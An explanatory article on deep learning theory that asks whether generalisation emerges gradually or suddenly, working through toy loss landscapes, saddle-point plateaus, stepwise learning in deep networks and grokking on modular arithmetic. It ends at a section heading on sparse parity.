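# Is generalisation in neural networks gradual or sudden? Training landscapes, local minima and fixed architectures

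## Generalisation, the training landscape and what "gradual" can mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the correct ones, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. If the network then does well on inputs that were not used in training, it generalises.

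Researchers disagree about how the ability to generalise develops. In some experiments it improves steadily, while in others the network does no better than guessing for most of its training and then improves over a short period. Training can also stall while the network is still far from a solution that its parameters could express.

### A line through three points

A model with two parameters is enough to introduce the basic quantities. Let the model be the line f(x) = wx + b, and let the training examples be the points (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 3). The training loss is the average squared error over the three points, which works out as

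L(w, b) = 0.5 + (2/3)(w − 1.5)² + (b − 1)².

No line passes through all three points, so the loss cannot reach zero. Its minimum is 0.5, at w = 1.5 and b = 1.

Gradient descent gets there in small steps. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter. Each step moves the parameters against the gradient, scaled by the learning rate η: new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient. With η = 0.15, each step removes 20 per cent of the distance between w and 1.5, and 30 per cent of the distance between b and 1. Large networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

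Now suppose that the three points came from the rule y = x + 1 plus noise of −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and that future inputs will be spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. The population loss is the average loss over everything this source could produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, calls it the population risk. Researchers can't compute it for real data, so they estimate it with the test loss, the average loss over examples kept out of training. Here the source is known, and the population loss is 2/3 + 0.75(w − 1)² + (b − 1)².

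| Step | w | b | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The training loss falls at every step. The population loss reaches its lowest value after step 6, then rises slowly as the slope moves past its true value of 1 to fit the noise in three training points. Generalisation therefore has a value at every step, but a smooth fall in training loss doesn't guarantee how that value will change. To say when a model began to generalise, we have to choose a threshold for that value.

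### New examples of the same kind and of a different kind

At x = 10 the rule gives 11, but the fully trained line gives 16. The line is a tolerable fit between −1.5 and 1.5 and a poor one far outside that interval. Testing it on new points from the old range would not reveal this.

The same gap separates a network that can add new pairs of three-digit numbers from one that can add longer numbers, and a language model that can handle new sentences from one that can handle new sentence structures. Zhao points out that for a finite task, such as a table of sums, the test set can be the entries missing from the training set, so that both come from the same source. Longer sums come from a different source, and Zhao gives a short impossibility argument for that case. Two rules can agree wherever training inputs can fall and give opposite answers elsewhere. Both rules produce identical training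 data, so a learner that sees only those data will learn the same thing in either case and be wrong in one of them. To succeed on a different kind of input, the learner needs something besides the examples, such as a bias in its architecture or training method towards one of the rules.

Generalisation can appear abruptly. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) reports on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, trained to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Every network fitted its training data. On sequences of length 100, accuracy went from chance (0.5) to perfect (1.0) across a sharp boundary, once the training set was large enough and the initial weights small enough. The proposed explanation is that internal states which agree with one another start to merge only beyond that boundary. When enough have merged, the network is running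 a finite procedure that works on sequences of any length.

### The landscape

The training landscape, or loss landscape, is the surface you get by plotting the training loss as a height above the space of all parameter settings. For the line, this surface is a bowl over a plane. A large language model's landscape has billions of horizontal directions.

The gradient gives the slope of the surface at a point, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature. Where the gradient is zero, the type of point depends on the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. If all are positive, the point is a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves. If all are negative, it is a maximum, and if the signs differ, it is a saddle point, from which some direction still leads down. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural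 Networks* (2024) warns that a two-dimensional slice of the landscape in random directions often makes a saddle look like a minimum when most of its curvatures are positive.

The line's Hessian has eigenvalues 4/3 and 2 everywhere, so its loss surface is a plain bowl. A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b has a more complicated one. With one training example, input 1 and output 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero and the loss is 1. The curvature there is −2 in the direction where a and b increase equally and +2 in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases, so the point is a saddle. Near the saddle the gradient is tiny, so the loss hardly changes for many steps, a stretch of training called a plateau.

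The minima of this loss form two curves where ab = 1, one with a and b both positive and the other with both negative. Descent in small steps leads to the positive curve from any start where a + b is above zero, and to the negative curve from any start where it is below zero. Each of these regions is a basin, a set of starting points from which descent reaches the same minimum or connected set of minima. At a = b = 1 the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve.

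A zero eigenvalue can also make the test inconclusive. With three factors, the loss is (abc − 1)², and its Hessian at the origin is entirely zero, even though the loss falls if all three parameters increase together. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) notes that saddles with no negative eigenvalues can occur in deeper networks and can be harder to escape.

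So we cannot tell from a flat loss curve alone why it is flat. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) uses "plateau" for a flat region of the landscape itself, and finds that such regions can consist of only local minima, only saddles, or both. Whether further training will help depends on which kind of region the network has reached. A local minimum is called spurious when a better setting exists elsewhere. Neither toy landscape above has a spurious minimum.

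The loss landscape of a large network is better pictured as wide connected valleys, as Huang and Deng describe, than as separate bowls. Two trained networks may have a ridge of high loss on the straight line between them and still be joined by a curved path along which the loss stays low. Basins are still useful for describing where a training run is heading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that restarted training from saved copies of a network with different SGD noise each time. Runs restarted from an early copy could end up in different basins, while runs restarted from a later copy tended to reach solutions with almost no ridge on the straight line between them.

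### Continuous change can still be abrupt

As the learning rate η shrinks, gradient descent takes smaller steps. In the limit, called gradient flow, the parameters follow a continuous path. An ordinary network's outputs and loss depend continuously on its parameters, so they also change continuously along this path. People who argue that generalisation is sudden therefore cannot mean that there is a literal discontinuity in the network.

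Real training takes steps of finite size, which can make it unstable. In the line example, each step multiplies the error in b by 1 − 2η, so the error grows when η is above 1. In general, gradient descent becomes unstable in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that used the whole training set at each step, in which the largest curvature climbed to about 2/η and then hovered there. Later work cited in the paper splits the resulting motion into a smooth average path and oscillations around it, so the continuous picture still describes the average path.

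The dispute is over how much of the total improvement happens within a short stretch of training. Suppose a score follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−λ(t − τ))), where t counts training steps, τ is the midpoint of the rise and λ is its steepness. The curve is continuous for every λ. It climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in about 4.4/λ steps, or 440 steps if λ is 0.01. That is gradual in a run of 1,000 steps, but in a run of 100,000 it takes up less than half a per cent of training, and most people would call it a jump.

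How sudden a rise looks also depends on the scale of the plot. Grokking is the rise of test accuracy long after training accuracy is near perfect, and plots of it often use a logarithmic time axis. On such an axis, a rise between steps 10,000 and 20,000 looks as wide as one between steps 10 and 20.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses a working definition in which a breakthrough starts at the step where the change over the next Δ steps most exceeds the change over the previous Δ. Any curve measured at a finite number of points has such a step, even one that bends gently. The formula therefore gives the time at which a breakthrough starts, but how abrupt the breakthrough is has to be measured separately.

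### What the axes measure

Zhao proposes that anyone claiming that an ability appears suddenly should specify the sequence of models under comparison, the distribution of questions, and the scoring function. Changing any of these may change the shape of the performance curve.

The sequence forms the horizontal axis. If it runs over training steps, every point is the same network as it moves across the landscape, and the continuity argument applies. If it runs over model size, each point is a separate network with its own training run. Gradient descent does not turn a network of one billion parameters into one of two billion by small steps, and nothing about it requires their abilities to be close. Claims about emergent abilities, where performance is near chance in smaller models and well above it in larger ones, are about model size. Evidence about one axis does not carry over to the other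 without further argument. The axis can also be the amount of training data, which usually means comparing separate runs too.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, studied these axes separately in language models. For training steps, they followed a single model of 1.5 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens, the words and word pieces that such a model predicts. For data, they trained one architecture in 50 runs, on 1 to 35 billion tokens each. For size, they trained 60 variants, with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each.

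The vertical axis can show loss or accuracy, for one skill or averaged over many. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines saved copies of Pythia, a 160-million-parameter language model. One test was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name not yet repeated. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's accuracy on this test dropped below chance and then recovered. The drop is not visible in its average loss on a fixed sample of text, which fell at every measured point over the same period, from 3.734 to 2.677.

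### Two positions

One view is that networks improve steadily and that sharp curves come from what the experimenter chose to plot. The average test loss of large networks follows smooth power laws in data, size and computation, as Simon and colleagues review. For sufficiently wide networks that stay close to their initial parameters, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that the training error is bounded by a quantity that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. Zhao describes a model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while its accuracy stays at zero, because one wrong answer remains slightly more probable. Even a real leap in performance may have gradual causes. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a language model. Many heads slowly developed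 the same behaviour, and their combined effect was a sharp rise.

The opposing view is that the thresholds are real and averages hide them. A sum of many steps at different times looks smooth, so a smooth total is no evidence that each part changes gradually. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on an individual token typically stays flat, drops within a short interval and levels off at a lower value, although the average over all tokens follows a power law. Loss is continuous, so a pass mark cannot have produced these drops.

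There is also a theory of how small steps could produce a large change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises a model by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel with two competing minima, one that memorises the training data and one that captures the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that with a penalty of strength p on large parameters, their total losses are 10p and 0.2 + 2p respectively. Both losses change continuously with p, but as p rises past 0.025, the solution with the lower loss switches from memorising to the rule. The original analysis covers simplified two-layer networks and algorithmic tasks, so applying it to language models is conjecture.

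Under Zhao's definition of a threshold, every finite system has a smooth curve, but the curves approach a step as the systems grow. A defender of real thresholds can then point to a rise that narrows with scale, without claiming that any single network jumps.

Each side can accept much of the other's evidence. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and leave open which of the rest reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism. The two sides disagree about what finer measurement should show. If improvement is steady, replacing a pass mark with a continuous score, or looking inside the network, should show a jump to be spread over a longer stretch of training. If the thresholds are real, splitting an average into single skills should reveal steps behind its gradual rise, and those steps should stay steep under a continuous score.

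## Why learning stalls and then speeds up

Even a network with only two parameters can have a loss curve that stays flat for a long time and then falls steeply, although the loss has no pass/fail threshold. This happens when the parameters are multiplied together. The gradient of each is then proportional to the size of the other, so both change slowly while they are small.

### One parameter, then two

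Suppose the correct output is a single number s, above zero. If the model's output is one parameter a, the loss is L = ½(s − a)². Under gradient flow, the small-step limit of gradient descent, a changes at the rate

da/dt = s − a.

If a starts at zero, a(t) = s(1 − e^(−t)). Progress is fastest at the beginning, with no plateau, and the loss falls by a factor of about 7.4 in every unit of time. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

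Now let the output be the product of two parameters, so that L = ½(s − ab)². The rates become

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

Like the earlier loss (ab − 1)², this one has a saddle at the origin, with curvature −s in the direction where a and b increase together and +s in the direction where one increases as the other decreases. Near the saddle, the product ab is negligible next to s, so the sum a + b grows like e^(st) while the difference a − b shrinks like e^(−st). From a small random start, a and b therefore soon become nearly equal. Descent escapes the saddle unless a + b starts at exactly zero.

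So we lose little by setting a = b from the outset. Writing u for the product ab, the two equations collapse into one:

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s. As u approaches s, the remaining error shrinks and the growth dies away. The exact solution from a starting value u₀ is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

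an S-shaped curve of height s and steepness 2s. Here are its timings for s = 1.

| Starting value of u | Time to reach 0.1 | Time to reach 0.9 | Length of the rise | Rise as a share of the time to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.35 | 4.55 | 2.2 | 48% |
| 0.000001 | 5.81 | 8.01 | 2.2 | 27% |
| 0.000000000001 | 12.72 | 14.91 | 2.2 | 15% |

The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 2.2 units of time from any of these starting values. A smaller starting value only lengthens the time before this rise, so the same smooth equation looks more sudden on a plot of the whole run.

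When u starts at one millionth, the loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.405 in the first 5.81 units of time, then drops to 0.005 in the next 2.2. During the apparent stall, u grows 100,000-fold, and ln u rises in an almost straight line. The growth is steady from the first step, but seeing it requires measuring ln u rather than the loss. If the training examples represent their source well, the test loss follows nearly the same curve, so generalisation has the same flat stretch.

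The plateau depends on both parameters being small. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the factors' effect on each other dynamical feedback, and point out that gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. If a starts at 3 and b at 0, again with s = 1, the gradient for b is large from the start. The product approaches 1 exponentially, without a plateau, and by the end b has risen to 0.33 and a only to 3.02. When the factors are this unbalanced, nearly all the learning happens in the smaller one, much as it would with a single parameter.

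### More layers that start small

With more than two small factors, the wait can become enormous. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, begin with a chain of weights that multiply one another. Suppose r of them start at a small value ε and the product of the rest is a constant κ. While the small weights remain small, each grows at the rate

dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1),

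where Γ is the correlation between the input and the target. With one small weight, the growth rate is constant. With two it is proportional to w, which gives exponential growth. With three it is proportional to w², so halving the weight cuts its growth rate to a quarter. Setting κΓ = 1, the times for the weights to reach 0.1 are as follows.

| Number of small weights | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
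|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

The times lengthen so much between two and three factors because the way down from the origin becomes much flatter. With two factors, the origin has a direction of negative curvature, so descent leaves it exponentially fast. With three or more, the Hessian at the origin is entirely zero, as it was for (abc − 1)².

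Rawal and DeWeese then prove that the same three regimes govern fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the previous layer. The time to leave the first saddle depends on r, the number of layers that start small. As ε shrinks, this time stays bounded if r is one, grows like log(1/ε) if r is two, and grows like ε^(−(r−2)) if r is three or more. Total depth, width and activation function (the nonlinear function each neuron applies) change only the constant factor.

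In the full network, Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the target times the input. The escape time is inversely proportional to Γ when the rest of the problem stays comparable. Γ comes directly from the training data, so it can be computed before training. Rawal and DeWeese did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used a single MNIST condition to set the constant, then predicted the escape times for other targets, other starting scales and the photographs. The measured times were close to the predictions, which also held up under ordinary gradient descent with finite steps and under SGD.

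The theorem assumes a smooth activation such as tanh, a network with a single output, and squared loss. Γ must also be above zero, and some simple targets fail this condition. If each input is −1 or 1 at random and the target is x₁x₂x₃, no single input is correlated with the target, and Γ is zero.

*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a measure for such cases called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs the network has to pick up at once. The target x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because the network can find x₁ first, use it to find x₂, and then use both to find x₃. The paper conjectures that, with d inputs, training time grows like d² for leaps of 1 or 2 and like d to the power of the leap above that, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, the factor is 1,000,000 for the first target and 10,000 for the second.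 The paper's proof covers a class of functions on Gaussian data, learned by two-layer networks under further technical conditions on SGD. There, the network finds the relevant inputs in sequence, moving from one saddle to the next.

### Several patterns, learned in order

A network usually has more than one thing to learn. The clearest account of how it learns them comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. These networks can only represent linear functions, but their training is nonlinear because the weights multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives formulas for the whole course of this training.

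The calculation starts from the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a strength s. In a table of living things and their properties, for example, the pattern that separates plants from animals may be much stronger than the one that separates robins from canaries. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights line up with the patterns, a two-layer network learns each pattern separately, according to du/dt = 2u(s − u).

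The time to learn a pattern of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong patterns first. Suppose there are three patterns, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, and u starts at 0.000001 for each.

| Strength of pattern | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 3.63 | 4.18 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 0 |

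The total loss starts at 10.5 and falls in three steps. The network learns the two stronger patterns long before the weakest reaches a tenth of its full strength. If the run stopped at t = 5, the loss would have barely changed for some time, but the network would have learned only 2 per cent of the weakest pattern.

A linear model without a hidden layer, trained on the same data with weights starting at zero, would have learned 90 per cent of every pattern by t = 2.3. Nam and colleagues compare single-layer and two-layer models on inputs of unequal variance. The single-layer model learns some features faster than others, but it starts learning all of them immediately. The two-layer model doesn't start learning the slower features until it has nearly learned the faster ones. The two-layer equation, with each input replaced by a ready-made skill and calibrated only on the first skill, closely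 matched the order and timing with which a small nonlinear network learned a set of sparse parity tasks.

The order depends on the gaps between strengths. If all three patterns had a strength of 1, they would rise together at about t = 6.9, and the loss would have one plateau and one drop.

The aligned start is a convenience, and without it the beginning of training looks different. Suppose the target is a matrix of rank one, pqᵀ, and the model is xyᵀ, where all four letters stand for vectors. The equation for x is

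dx/dt = p(q·y) − x|y|².

The first term pulls x towards the correct direction p, but its strength depends on how far y already points along q. The second term shrinks x. In 100 dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically have an overlap of only about 0.1, so at first the shrinking dominates. The loss drops quickly as the useless parts of x and y decay, stalls while the useful parts are still small, and then drops again along an S-curve. An attention head has four matrices that must fit together in this way, so more pieces have to align before any of them receives a strong gradient.

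Whether learning stalls at first depends on the rank of the target. In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, targets of rank 1 and rank 10 produce a plateau, but a target of rank 100 does not. At full rank the model has 100 pairs of random vectors, which already cover every direction the target uses, so there is a useful gradient from the start. If the vectors all start close to zero instead of at an ordinary size, there is an initial plateau at any rank.

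### From one saddle to the next

At about t = 2.6 in the three-pattern example, the network has learned the pattern of strength 4 and almost nothing of the others. If the others were at exactly zero, the gradient would vanish, because the first pattern would have no error left and the remaining parameters would be at the saddle of their own two-factor loss. The network is therefore close to a new saddle, which is also the best solution available to a network with one hidden neuron.

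*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) proves that wide networks generally contain the solutions of narrower ones. When a narrow network's gradient is zero, adding a neuron in the right way leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. One method is to copy an existing neuron's incoming weights and split its outgoing weight between the two copies, for example 30 per cent to one and 70 per cent to the other. Each copy's gradient is then a multiple of one that was already zero. Another method, for neurons that output zero when their incoming weights are zero, is to add a neuron whose weights are all zero.

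In both cases, the wider network has a point of zero gradient where it computes the same function as the narrow one. Under mild conditions that point is a saddle, because the extra neuron adds a direction in which the loss decreases that the narrow network lacked. The argument also applies to convolutional kernels and attention heads, and to networks of any depth.

The routes between these saddles follow from a symmetry. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical. A neuron whose weights are all zero also stays at zero, provided it outputs zero there. A wide network with duplicate or zero neurons therefore behaves like a narrower one throughout training. If the neurons are only nearly duplicate or nearly zero at the start, the network behaves like the narrower one for a while, and its loss falls towards the lowest value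 the narrower network can reach. Learning then slows because the network has reached the next saddle. The small differences keep growing until another neuron starts to compute something distinct, and the loss falls again.

Zhang and colleagues find two different reasons why the network usually adds one unit at a time rather than all of them together. In linear networks, the reason is that the data contain patterns of different strengths, and the weights along stronger patterns grow faster. Near the origin, the weights along a pattern of strength s grow with time t like e^(st). With strengths of 4 and 2 and weights that start at 0.001, the weight along the weaker pattern is still only about 0.03 when the one along the stronger pattern reaches 1. By then every neuron has turned towards the strongest pattern, so a hundred neurons behave like a single neuron.

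In networks whose hidden units depend on the square of their weights, including a simplified form of attention, the reason lies in the random start. The equation dv/dt = v² gives a rough picture of how these units grow. Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.009. When the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second has reached only 0.083. The first unit was 11 per cent larger at the start and is now about twelve times larger. If both had started ten times smaller, the first would be more than a hundred times larger by the time it reached 1.

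These two explanations lead to different predictions. Adding neurons to a linear network should make little difference, because all its neurons follow the same pattern. Adding heads to the simplified attention model should shorten its plateaus, because the random starting values then lie closer together. Both predictions held in the paper's simulations. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau except the first from the linear network, but did not remove the attention model's plateaus.

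In this theory, a function's complexity is the number of units the architecture needs to express it. That number is the rank of the map for a linear network, the number of kinks in the output for a two-layer ReLU network, and the number of heads for an attention model. Each saddle corresponds to a network with one or a few more units than the last, so complexity rises in steps even though the parameters move continuously.

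The theorems establish that the saddles and the routes exist, but not that training follows them. Zhang and colleagues analyse that question only for two-layer linear and squared networks, partly by heuristic argument. They also describe exceptions. In a tanh network with small initial weights, the neurons line up as they do in a linear one, but two tanh neurons that point the same way and differ in size do not add up to a single tanh neuron, so nothing steers the network to the next saddle. A linear network with one output has no staircase either, because one hidden neuron is enough to fit the target. Similarly, Rawal and DeWeese find that when a nonlinear network has one output and the target contains several features, the features grow together in fixed proportions during the first escape, instead of one after another.

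### What is proved for deep ReLU networks

The most common activation function in the theory is ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU has a kink at zero, the loss has no Hessian at the origin, and the curvature argument for the two-factor model doesn't apply. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) uses a scaling property instead. Multiplying all the weights of a network with L layers by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. This lets the paper treat the direction of the weights separately from their size. The direction settles while the weights are still tiny. The weights then grow rapidly in that direction, and the loss drops.

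The paper's main theorem describes the fastest of these escape directions. Along it, the weight matrices in deeper layers are close to rank one, and the ReLUs there have almost no effect. Closeness to rank one is measured by the ratio between a matrix's largest and second-largest singular values. The guaranteed ratio in layer ℓ grows like ℓ^(1/4), so it only doubles when the layer is sixteen times deeper. The early layers may be more complicated. For example, the paper constructs a small dataset for which the fastest escape has a first matrix of rank two.

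The paper also proves that extra layers do not lower the best escape speed. But this speed is a coefficient in the growth equation, and it does not make the wait short. In networks with more than two layers, the wait still grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the size of the initial weights.

The result assumes small initial weights and covers only the first escape from a saddle. It describes the fastest escape direction, but a run from a particular random start may settle on a slower one. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the pattern continues at later saddles, with the network passing information through a progressively wider bottleneck.

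Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study later saddles where some hidden neurons are active and the others have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that a run starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the tiny weights of the inactive neurons hardly grow but turn towards a definite direction. The same happens near the origin. In their experiments, training then left the saddle and approached another of the same kind, but they do not prove this step. Their account of how training gets from the origin to the first such saddle excludes plain ReLU, although it allows ReLU raised to a higher power.

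Larger networks can also learn in steps. Rawal and DeWeese cite experiments in which image models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, showed stepwise loss curves as researchers varied the scale of the initial weights or the strength of feature learning.

Most of these results assume small initial weights. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the plateaus gradually shortened as the random initial weights were made larger. At intermediate scales, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, but with shorter pauses between stages. With large random weights, the stages generally disappear and the loss falls smoothly, as it does for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values.

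Large initial weights can still produce plateaus if they are arranged like those of a narrower network. Zhang and colleagues gave linear networks large initial weights of low rank, plus a small disturbance. The loss fell exponentially from the first step and reached plateaus only later.

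## Progress that test accuracy does not show

The plateaus described so far are in the training loss. In grokking, the training loss is already near zero but test accuracy stays low, sometimes for hundreds of times as long as the network took to fit its training examples. The best-studied cases are small networks that learn arithmetic. Researchers have worked out what some of these networks compute once they generalise, then looked for the same computation in copies of them saved earlier in training.

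### Division modulo 97

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 98 becomes 1. The quotient a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

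The network trained on half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. Engineers usually stop training once a network overfits like this. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team at OpenAI found the effect by accidentally letting a network train for much longer than usual.

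The delay depends on the amount of data. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries used for training, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table.

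### What the trained network computes

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, about 3,830, for training and the rest for testing. Every step used all the training pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 steps.

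The finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It then combines the representations of a and b using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

The network adds the numbers by adding their angles. Adding a full turn leaves an angle unchanged, just as adding a multiple of 113 leaves the answer unchanged. For each possible answer c, the network computes a score, called a logit, which is approximately a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies w. Each cosine is 1 when c is correct.

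A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer wrong by 8 corresponds to 112/113 of a turn, whose cosine is 0.998, while the right answer's cosine is 1. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For an error of 8, their cosines are 1.00, −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. With equal weights, the wrong answer would score 1.40 and the right one 5.

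Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the directions that carry the five frequencies from the signals reaching the output layer, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

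### Three phases of training

Knowing the final method made it possible to define two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms inside the network. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the five key frequencies and a constant, so it measures how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed from the logits. If the network has memorised its training pairs, removing them should raise this loss only slightly, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

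| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the training loss and test loss change little, but the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network's answers to the training pairs increasingly depend on the five frequencies. By step 9,400 the general method is in place, but the network still fails on new pairs because the memorised part also contributes to the logits. This contribution favours the right answer on training pairs but interferes on new ones. Test performance improves suddenly when the interference disappears.

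Progress was therefore gradual throughout the apparent stall, at least in this network. But the measures are limited as a forecasting tool. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier copies of the network. Someone watching this run live would not have known which five frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues also could not use the measures to predict when the test loss would drop.

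In another of their experiments, they gave the network enough data to close the gap between training and test loss, but both losses still fell sharply after a wait. A shortage of data therefore explains why test performance lags behind training performance, but not why the loss falls so steeply. The steep fall resembles the S-curve produced by two factors that must grow together.

### Why weight decay removes the memorised solution

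Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent at each step, in addition to the usual update. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient would halve about every 693 steps and shrink to 1 per cent of its size over the 4,600 steps of the clean-up phase. A weight therefore persists only if it keeps lowering the training loss.

Both solutions fit the training pairs, so the training loss alone gives little reason to replace one with the other. They differ in how large their weights need to be. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a circuit, a group of weights that together carry out one computation, as efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because there is more to store, while the general method stays the same.

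As an example with invented numbers, suppose the general method needs 60 units of squared weight for each unit it adds to the logit of the right answer, and memorising needs 0.02 units per training example to do the same. With 3,830 examples, memorising needs about 77. Shifting one unit of logit from memorising to the general method leaves the training loss unchanged and saves 17 units of squared weight, so descent with weight decay moves in that direction. With 2,000 examples, memorising needs only 40, so descent moves towards memorising instead. The two methods need the same squared weight at 3,000 examples.

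*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* predicted such a critical dataset size and then confirmed it. It also predicted two effects that nobody had reported. In the first, called ungrokking, a network that has grokked loses test accuracy when it is trained further on a dataset below the critical size. In the second, called semi-grokking, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size settles at a middling test accuracy. These successful predictions are better evidence for the theory than its fit to the original curves.

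Efficiency explains why the network ends up with the general circuit, but not why it learns another solution first. The general circuit must also be slower to learn, as it would be if each part received little gradient until it began to work with the others.

Weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues, however, found no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning anything in training that favours simpler solutions. The "slingshot", an instability in some optimisers, may explain the difference by acting as an accidental regulariser. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also quantifies grokking without weight decay in a simple model with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones. In this model, the weight on the useful feature can approach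 its correct value while leftover contributions from the irrelevant features keep test accuracy below its target.

### Sparse parity

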